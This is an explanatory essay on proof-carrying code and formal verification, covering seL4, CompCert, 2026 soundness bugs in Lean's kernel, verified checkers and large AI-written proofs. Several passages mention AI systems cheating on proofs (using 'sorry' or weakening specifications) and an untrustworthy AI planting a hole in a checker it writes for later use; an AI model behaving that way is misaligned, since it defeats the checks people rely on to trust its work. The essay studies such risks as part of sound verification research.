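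These results show that checking a proof can be quick and that a proof can replace run-time checks. They are much weaker evidence about how hard proofs are to find, since the longest filter had 47 instructions and none had a loop. The comparison with software fault isolation was also slightly uneven, because the filters that used it could read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory around the packet, which is a looser policy than the others enforced.

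### Proving safety from the machine itself

In this scheme the host has to trust the verification-condition generator as well as the proof checker. If a bug makes the generator produce the wrong formula, even a valid proof of that formula doesn't show that the code is safe. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, points out that the generator in one later system, built by Cedilla Systems, was 23,000 lines of C. Such systems also had built-in rules about data types, which their designers had proved sound only on paper.

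Appel's alternative has no generator. The host instead publishes a description of the processor in formal logic. A state of the machine is the contents of its registers and memory, and the description defines which state can follow which. For an instruction that loads a number from memory, the definition requires that:

- the target register in the new state holds the number from the given address;
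- all other registers and the memory stay the same;
- the policy allows the program to read that address.

If the policy forbids the read, the current state has no successor. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a successor. The theorem thus includes a full description of the imaginary machine that gets stuck. It represents the program as a list of integers, exactly as stored in memory, and the description covers how the processor decodes each integer into an instruction, so nobody has to trust an assembler, the tool that turns readable instructions into integers.

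For the array program, the producer would have to prove that no run starting from the precondition reaches a state without a successor. The backward rules in the table would still help, but the producer would first have to prove them as theorems about the processor, and the host would check those proofs too.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reported how small the trusted part could become. Its system for the Sparc processor needed fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, a system of the older kind for Java programs. Ordinary Java virtual machines, the software that runs Java programs, needed between 50,000 and 200,000.

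The checker made up only 803 of the roughly 2,700 lines. The other 1,865 defined the logic, the processor and what "safe" means, and more than half of these described what the Sparc's instructions do. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, which is about right, but the specification was more than twice as long as the checker, even though it covered a single processor and little more than memory safety. A mistake in the specification would have let the producer prove the wrong theorem.

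Foundational proofs are also much longer, because they start from basic logic. Checking a sample proof of general lemmas about Sparc programs took 9.4 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, while checking the proof for a packet filter took a few milliseconds on a much slower one. Appel and colleagues proposed sending such lemmas once, so that each later program would need only a short proof that refers to them.

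The Princeton team used typed assembly language to generate these proofs automatically. Source code usually contains types, such as "this variable is a pointer to a pair of integers". Most compilers discard the types after checking them, but a type-preserving compiler translates them into assembly language along with the code. There, they describe what each register holds at each point in the program. These descriptions supply the invariants that Necula and Lee had to write by hand.

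Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, reports that all the system's components were in place by 2005, after six years of work. The system compiled Standard ML programs to Sparc machine code and produced a machine-checkable proof that the code was memory-safe.

### From memory safety to any specification

Appel advised anyone who wanted automatic proofs of safety to think of type checking rather than earlier attempts to prove programs correct. Type checking works because a compiler can follow a fixed procedure, but it covers only properties that the types can express. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof-carrying code for any property that people can specify. This requires solving the harder problem of proving programs correct, and they rely on AI to find the proofs.

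The 1996 scheme also allows richer properties, because a safety policy can include a postcondition as well as a precondition. Necula and Lee set the postcondition to "true" for their packet filters, so it added no requirement. In the array example, the host could instead require that if r3 < r2, then r0 ends up holding the number at address r1 + r3. The generator would start from this statement at line 4 and work backwards as before.

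For the correct program, the extra part of the formula reduces to the claim that the number at r1 + r3 equals itself. For the faulty version that always loads the first element, it becomes the claim that the number at r1 equals the number at r1 + r3. This is false for most arrays, so the faulty program would no longer pass.

Necula and Lee's examples also went a little beyond ordinary memory protection. In one, a program could change an entry in a kernel table only if a tag stored next to it was not zero. Necula and Lee suggested proving that programs release locks on shared resources. They also suggested letting a code producer propose a new policy, which the host would accept if it implied some basic notion of safety.

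Proving that a program computes the right result, rather than only that it is memory-safe, requires little change to the mechanism but more work. One memory-safety policy can serve every packet filter, because no filter should read outside its packet. A specification of what a program should compute has to be written for that program, or at least for that kind of program. The proof must also show why the algorithm works, which a compiler cannot infer from the types.

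Longer proofs could take longer to check, so Tegmark and Omohundro have the operating system record the proofs it has already checked. A simple way to do this is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the program with the specification it met. When the program next starts, the system computes the fingerprint again and looks it up.

This works well for software that people install once and run many times. Every update or stricter specification would need a fresh check. The stored list would also need protection, since an attacker who could add a fingerprint to it would not need a proof. A cache doesn't help when each action needs its own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that AI systems might have to prove that the actions they recommend are safe, in some cases while the actions are taking place. A robot that faces a new situation every second would need a new proof every second, and the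 checking time would matter for each one.

### What experts proved by hand

People proved large programs correct long before AI could help. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, which they say took "gargantuan effort". It is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the few functions that must run with full control of the hardware. Most other services, such as file systems and networking, run outside it as ordinary programs, and seL4 keeps them from interfering with one another.

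The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code behaves as an abstract specification allows. They worked in two stages, with a specification of intermediate detail between the abstract one and the code. At each stage, they showed that every step the more detailed version can take matches a step the more abstract one permits. They finished in July 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of C.

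Designing and writing the kernel took the team about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 more, 11 on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that proving a similar kernel with these tools would take only 6 person-years. Most of the effort went into finding and proving more than 150 invariants, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Proving the C code correct exposed 144 defects, on top of 16 that people had found by using the kernel and adapting it to another processor.

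Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. If this holds, a specification ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into modules helps if they depend on each other very little, but the parts of a microkernel are closely connected. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so nobody is likely to verify one by hand.

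The proofs for seL4 have since grown to well over a million lines. They now show that it can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that one program cannot read another's data without permission, change it or starve it of resources. These guarantees still depend on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- A few hundred lines of assembly code, and about 1,200 lines that start the system, are correct.
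- The processor works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, secrets leak only through channels that the model includes. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

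The proofs are also limited to seL4 running on a single processor core, as Heiser notes, although work to extend them to several cores is under way.

The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. The team later removed this assumption on some processors with a tool that proves that the compiler's output matches the C code. The tool has to do this for each new build, much as a host checks each new piece of proof-carrying code.

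Xavier Leroy, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, led a project that proved a compiler correct once and for all. The compiler, CompCert, translates C into machine-level code for several processors. Its main theorem is that if the source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the output behaves only in ways that the source program allows. In 2009 Leroy reported that the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now named Rocq), about three-quarters of them proof. In his tests, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its usual optimisation setting.

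CompCert's theorem relies on its formal definitions of C and of each processor's assembly language being accurate. Users also have to trust the software that turns the verified compiler into a runnable program, the assembler and linker that produce the final machine code, and Coq itself. If the source program has a mistake, the compiled program will have it too.

Neither seL4 nor CompCert is proof-carrying code in the 1996 sense, because the computer that runs them does not check a proof first. Users either trust that the developers checked the proofs or check the proofs themselves on another machine. Still, the two programs give the best evidence of what a large proof achieves in practice. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing C compilers with millions of randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tested translated some programs wrongly, but the translation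 errors they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these errors, further testing found no more in six years of computing time.

A recent audit of seL4 had a similar result. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that version 17.0.0 fixed a number of problems, some affecting security. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them. All were in unverified versions of the kernel or in code outside the proofs.

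## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

A chip that runs only proven code offers no protection if an attacker can get its proof checker to accept a false proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore leave the checker to people, and they cite Metamath's 300-line checker as an example of how short one can be. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, has a much larger kernel, the part that checks proofs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several ways to make it accept false proofs.

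### What a kernel does

Metamath's checker contains almost no logic or mathematics. Its main operation is to replace the placeholders in a stored rule with other text. One such rule is that from P and "if P, then Q", you may conclude Q. Suppose the earlier steps of a proof have established these two lines:

- n is a multiple of 4
- if n is a multiple of 4, then n is even

The next step cites the rule, with "n is a multiple of 4" as P and "n is even" as Q. The checker substitutes these into the rule, compares the result with the two lines symbol by symbol, and adds "n is even" to the statements proved so far.

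The checker has little to do because the proof records every choice. If each step of a ten-step proof could use any of 1,000 earlier results, someone looking for the proof has 10^30 possible sequences to search, while the checker makes only ten comparisons.

Besides the 300-line proof checker, users have to trust a separate file in which Metamath keeps the rules of logic and the axioms of set theory.

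Lean's kernel is thousands of lines of C++. It uses type theory, in which every expression has a type. Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that this turns paradoxical objects, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, into syntax errors. As in Necula and Lee's checker, a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

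That comparison can involve a lot of calculation. Lean treats 2 + 2 and 4 as the same expression, so a proof need not spell out the arithmetic, but the kernel has to be able to do it. Checking time is therefore not proportional to the length of the proof. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 checkers, the official kernel takes 14 seconds on one test file of 111 kilobytes and 0.4 seconds on another of 3.6 megabytes.

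Much of the remaining complexity comes from inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build an object. For example, a whole number is either zero or one more than another whole number. The kernel uses each definition to generate rules for reasoning about the type, such as proof by induction. These rules work like new axioms, so an error in generating them can make the logic inconsistent.

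Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, in which interactions between many features had caused a series of bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a project to verify a Lean checker, says they largely succeeded. Nobody reported a soundness bug, meaning one that lets the kernel accept a false proof, in any release of Lean 3.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a formal methods researcher, published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean 4, the current version of Lean, accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

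In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the error to nested inductive types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. The kernel handles these by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If part of the original definition did not appear in any of the object's components, the kernel dropped it from the auxiliary type before checking it. An attacker could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

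Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the software that processes such code catches the bad expression. Kumar's proof instead used metaprogramming, in which a program builds definitions and sends them directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel missed, but the old version of nanoda accepted it because of an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type's name. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

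On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team published a fix an hour later. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied its method for inductive types. Checkers therefore provide independent evidence only if their authors wrote them independently.

### More bugs, including one outside the kernel

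Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found further programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, on the hunt for soundness bugs. Lean's release notes describe two kinds of soundness bug. Some worked only while a malicious program was running in the same process as the kernel. Others still worked when someone exported the proof to a file and checked it again elsewhere.

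In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug outside the kernel, in the run-time, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, 2026) explains that the bug affected a function for extracting part of a text. If a program tried to extract one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Lean has an optional proof method that runs compiled code and accepts the result as correct. Ilunga's team used this method to prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

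They had found the bug while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. The Lean team fixed the memory problem in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days. A careful user could have spotted the false proof, because Lean lists trust in the compiler as an extra axiom.

For proof-carrying code, a mismatch of this kind is dangerous even if nobody uses that proof method. A programmer could have given a valid proof that a Lean program never reveals a secret text, and the compiled program might still have printed it. The run-time also had an earlier memory bug, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, according to *Who watches the watchers*.

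### The dispute over large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode within days. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that systems like Lean and Rocq put far too much into their kernels. In set theory or simple type theory, the kernel needs only a few basic principles. Developers can construct inductive types and recursive functions from these outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is laborious, and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few.

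Paulson also objects to storing proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Robin Milner showed half a century ago that a programming language can protect theorems as a special type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. A system built this way doesn't have to keep the proofs. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted, and he considered stored proofs a cumbersome and unreliable backup.

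De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but covers some of the same ground. De Moura thinks independent checking still works, because the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. The bugs Selsam helped find are also better evidence for rechecking than Paulson had seen, since nanoda caught them all, but they came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone had relied on.

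De Moura called suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker can bypass the rest of Lean's software, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad definition on its own. The same applies to a chip that receives programs from strangers. The chip also needs a stored proof, or something like one. Otherwise it would have to rerun the steps the producer used to find the proof, which could mean running untrusted code and repeating a long search.

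Paulson has the better case on kernel size. Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he considers the theory of nested inductive types plausible but agrees that the code for them involves messy bookkeeping. He has since written a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from a few very basic ones and proves that the resulting rules hold. This suggests that much of the work could move out of the kernel, which Lean's developers are now trying to simplify.

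### A checker with its own proof

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. At the end of July he asked Anthropic's model Claude to write one that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

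The next approach was to prove the checker correct in advance. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets each type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set. The main theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, such an interpretation exists for the whole collection. The empty set has no members, so an accepted collection cannot contain a proof of a contradiction.

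Gödel's work implies that a proof like this has to assume something stronger than the logic it is about. Con-leche's proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) cites an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are very large infinite sets. It also proves that the two systems agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. This easily includes statements about what a program does on its inputs. Few mathematicians expect anyone to find a contradiction in these axioms, and it is hard to see how an attacker could plan on finding one.

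A correct algorithm can still fail if the compiler or the run-time has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The translation, con-ron, uses a different compiler and run-time, so one bug is unlikely to affect both programs.

The proofs don't make these checkers slow. In October, con-leche needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, and took about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Lean Kernel Arena's more recent figures convert instruction counts into processor time at a fixed rate:

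| Checker | Language | Time to check Mathlib (minutes) | Tests declined, out of 247 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official kernel | C++ | 33.7 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 | 2 |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 | 9 |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.55 | 9 |

None of the four checkers gave a wrong answer. A checker declines a test when it doesn't support a feature the test uses. Declining is safe, but a chip that relied on such a checker would reject some valid programs.

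Lean now comes with all of these checkers and lean4lean, and a single command rechecks a project with each of them. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might otherwise lead to a wrong answer.

Someone who relies on con-leche still has to trust:

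- the set theory that its proof assumes;
- the official Lean kernel, which checked that proof;
- the compiler, the run-time (including its code for very large numbers) and the processor;
- the statement of the theorem they are checking, which may not mean what they think it does.

Using con-ron as well reduces the risk from the compiler and the run-time. Carneiro's project may soon add a third verified kernel, lean4lean, whose code closely follows the official kernel's. De Moura expects the work to take a few more months.

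### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The first famous test came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it.

Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard had described two opposite attitudes to such proofs. Some people think a theorem must be correct if Lean accepts it. Others think Lean's soundness bugs and the tendency of AI systems to cheat make a Lean check nearly worthless. Buzzard proposed several tests for deciding each case.

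The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed every check within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several checkers, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the proof. They read it from an exported file that could not run code, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not interfere.

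That file is about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug Trail of Bits found, but he confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that exploited the bug would have shown an extra axiom.

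The copies of con-leche and con-ron bundled with the latest Lean release at first declined the proof, because it contained a kind of inductive type they did not support. Mathematicians could download a newer version of con-leche that did support it, but a chip with a fixed checker could not have run a program with such a proof.

### An AI-written checker and a superhuman adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro would not let AI write the checker, for the good reason that an untrustworthy AI could leave a hole in it to use later. Con-leche breaks that rule but follows the logic of the rest of their plan. Claude wrote the code and the proof, an existing checker confirmed the proof, and people have to understand only what the theorem states. A hole in con-leche's algorithm would make that theorem false, so to hide one, Claude would also have had to get the official kernel to accept a proof of a false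 theorem.

This isn't far-fetched, given the bugs found that summer. But con-leche's proof is a single, fixed proof that researchers can examine at leisure with every checker they have, whereas a chip may need to check a new proof from a stranger at any moment. A very short checker might be most useful for the one-time job of checking con-leche's proof, if someone translated the proof into that checker's language. People still have to start with at least one checker that they trust for reasons other than a formal proof.

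Events in 2026 support Tegmark and Omohundro's assumption that a capable adversary will find flaws that people have missed. People had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over years of use, but researchers using strong AI models then found several within weeks. So far, people have directed these efforts. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Two Lean users, who together wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will withstand expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours.

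Experts were bound to look closely at a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which made the bug easy to catch. An attacker would more likely submit a false proof of a routine claim, such as that a software update never writes outside its own memory, and nobody would have a reason to doubt it. A quick fix like the Lean team's would also help less, since a malicious program could do its damage before anyone noticed the bug.

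Requiring several independent checkers to agree makes such an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in each one. A verified checker gives stronger protection, since even a superhuman adversary can't find a flaw in an algorithm that has none. The adversary would need a flaw elsewhere, such as in the compiler or the run-time. Proofs can rule out some of those flaws too. Candle, a verified version of the small proof assistant HOL Light, has a soundness proof that extends to the machine code the processor runs. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for anyone mainly concerned with soundness. Its proof still assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly.

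## AI systems that write the code and its proof

A trustworthy checker is useful only if someone supplies proofs for it to check. Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan calls for proofs about all the software that runs on powerful hardware. They therefore put "Automate formal verification" first on their list of research challenges and hoped that AI would soon be able to do it.

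### Proof finding as a search

The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a search program can guess freely because the checker rejects every wrong candidate, so a bad guess only wastes time. Tegmark and Omohundro compare proof search to chess and Go. The number of possible continuations in those games also grows exponentially, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned to search them very well.

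They expected large gains from splitting a goal into smaller ones. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and each step offers two options. A blind search may have to try 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If someone finds a halfway statement that takes 20 steps to prove, and from which the goal follows in another 20, the two searches cover 2^20 combinations each, about 2 million in total. With three such statements, evenly spaced, there are four searches of 2^10 combinations each, about 4,000 in total.

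Someone still has to find the right intermediate statement. If 1,000 statements look plausible and only one works, trying them all could mean checking about 2 billion combinations, still about 500 times fewer than 1.1 trillion. Language models can narrow the search because they have learned from human arguments which intermediate statements tend to help. Tegmark and Omohundro thought programs would suit this method. Programmers already divide their code into functions, and good programmers have an informal reason why each one works.

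### How a model writes verified code

Bursuc and colleagues tested language models by giving them specifications with gaps where the code and the proof belonged. The model filled the gaps, and a verifier checked the result. If the check failed, the model got the error messages and tried again.

One of their tasks is to add two numbers written in binary. Each number is a list of digits with the units first, so 6 is the list 0, 1, 1. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s, and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. An attempt might go like this:

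1. The model drafts code that adds the digits position by position and carries, as people do on paper.
2. It states a loop invariant: after i positions, D + c × 2^i = A + B. Here D is the value of the digits written so far, c is the carry, and A and B are the values of the first i digits of the two inputs.
3. The verifier confirms that the invariant holds at the start, when everything is zero, and that each pass through the loop preserves it. But it can't prove that the final result equals the sum.
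4. The model reads the error message and notices that its code drops the last carry. For 1 + 1, the code writes 0, carries 1 and returns 0. The model changes the code to add the last carry as an extra digit.
5. The verifier now accepts the sum but can't prove that the extra digit is 0 or 1, because the invariant doesn't limit the size of the carry.
6. The model adds "c is 0 or 1" to the invariant, and the verifier accepts the program.

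The first failure was caused by a bug in the code, and the second by a gap in the proof of code that was already correct. The model has to infer from the error message whether the problem is in the code or the proof.

### Test results up to 2025

Tegmark and Omohundro's evidence in 2023 came from mathematics. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems in a Metamath test, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. People had already proved all these theorems, few of which concerned software. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan, but suspected that theorem proving was in a "pre-revolution stage".

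They also asked for a large collection of verification problems to measure progress. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, published one in September 2025. It has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The group took the problems from coding exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier benchmarks, and removed any existing solutions.

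A solution first had to pass a script that looked for known ways to cheat, such as using Lean's command "sorry", which accepts a statement without a proof, or changing the specification so that anything would satisfy it. The verifier then had to accept the whole file. Models had five attempts at each task, or ten on an especially hard set.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
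| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus/Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The benchmark's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model did that well. They cover only part of the collection, a little over 2,000 tasks in each language. Bursuc and colleagues left out tasks that failed their quality checks, and reported separately on about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

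They suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Dafny's integers have no size limit, while Verus has to handle Rust's fixed-size integers, which can overflow. The Lean code that the models had trained on was mainly mathematics rather than programs. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof all the time, whereas the models saw it only five times.

The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs. They succeeded less often as their solutions grew longer, although most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. On the hard set, which involves arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% of the tasks in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of solved tasks, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language.

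DafnyBench is an older test in which the model gets a finished program and has to supply only the proof. The best single-model score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later. Bursuc and colleagues emphasise a rise to 96%, but that figure again combines several models.

By 2026, researchers were testing agents that could run the verifier at any time. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that also asks the model to write the specification. They judged the agent's specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems. Bursuc and colleagues had earlier tested nine models on CLEVER's 161 problems with the specifications supplied, and together the models solved only 8%. The two percentages measure different skills, so comparing them does not show how much better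 the agent was at proofs.

### Kleppmann's forecast

In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the formal methods company Galois reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself, but still needed him as a "project manager" to guide it through the whole job.

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream, for two main reasons (*Prediction*, 2025). Cheaper proofs would make it worthwhile to verify much more software, and people would need a better way to trust AI-written code than reading it all. He thought language models were ideal for writing proofs because the checker rejects any nonsense. He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but Lean's soundness bugs have since shown that this was too optimistic. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification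 Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of his post, he extrapolated from experts working with AI to full automation within years.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) revisited the same prediction 11 months later and concluded that it had come true. He cited a growing number of start-ups and interest from the people leading development of major AI coding tools. But he added that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that the label alone gives him little confidence in a system. Interest is also a poor measure of how much software people have verified. A study Anthropic published in October 2026 gives better evidence.

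### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how it and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. All of the libraries were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

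To fuzz a library, developers write small test programs that pass a string of bytes to one part of it. A fuzzer then checks that each program runs properly on the inputs it happens to try. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code to catch mistakes). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Because the tests already existed, nobody had to write a new specification for each library.

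Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. The theorems are about the compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, as in Appel's foundational proof-carrying code. People still have to trust the formal model of the computer. It covers the processor, the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes that the program does only one thing at a time.

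Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs come to 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that one program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

Proofs of this size would be awkward for proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee's packet filters had proofs about three times as large as the code. Claude's would be more than 300 times as large, at a rough guess of 40 characters per line and four bytes per instruction. Producers could send the common parts once, as Appel and colleagues proposed for their lemmas, but a device would still have to check the new parts of each program's proof.

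The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a reserved block of memory) in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Some of the proofs therefore cover only a repaired version of a library, not the older copies that people still have installed.

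The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, not everything that the 123 libraries can do.
- Claude could not prove the property for some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these.
- The proofs apply to RISC-V programs. Most personal computers and phones use other processors, so they run different machine code, which a different part of the compiler produced.
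- A program can give a wrong answer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools look for.

Anthropic is also publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with parts of the system that users have to trust, and has invited others to check them.

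In two smaller cases, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote a Rust program that runs a subset of Python and verified it with Verus. These proofs are closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, but each needed its own specification.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

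The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard started a project to formalise it in Lean in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude finished a formal proof in 11 days in 2026. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib.

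Claude's early attempts failed. Dozens of copies worked at the same time, and after some initial success they lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The work succeeded after Anthropic's researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the statements in the project and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. It also stores statements separately from their proofs, which makes Lean faster, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

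The proof splits goals in the same way as Tegmark and Omohundro's arithmetic, on a very large scale. It has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, according to a technical report from Anthropic. Without boilerplate, it is 10.5 million lines long, or an average of fewer than 20 lines per theorem or lemma.

Claude produced about six billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes), or about 460 for every line of the finished proof. A line of Lean takes only a small fraction of that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning and failed attempts. Smaller jobs cost much less. In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions over three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

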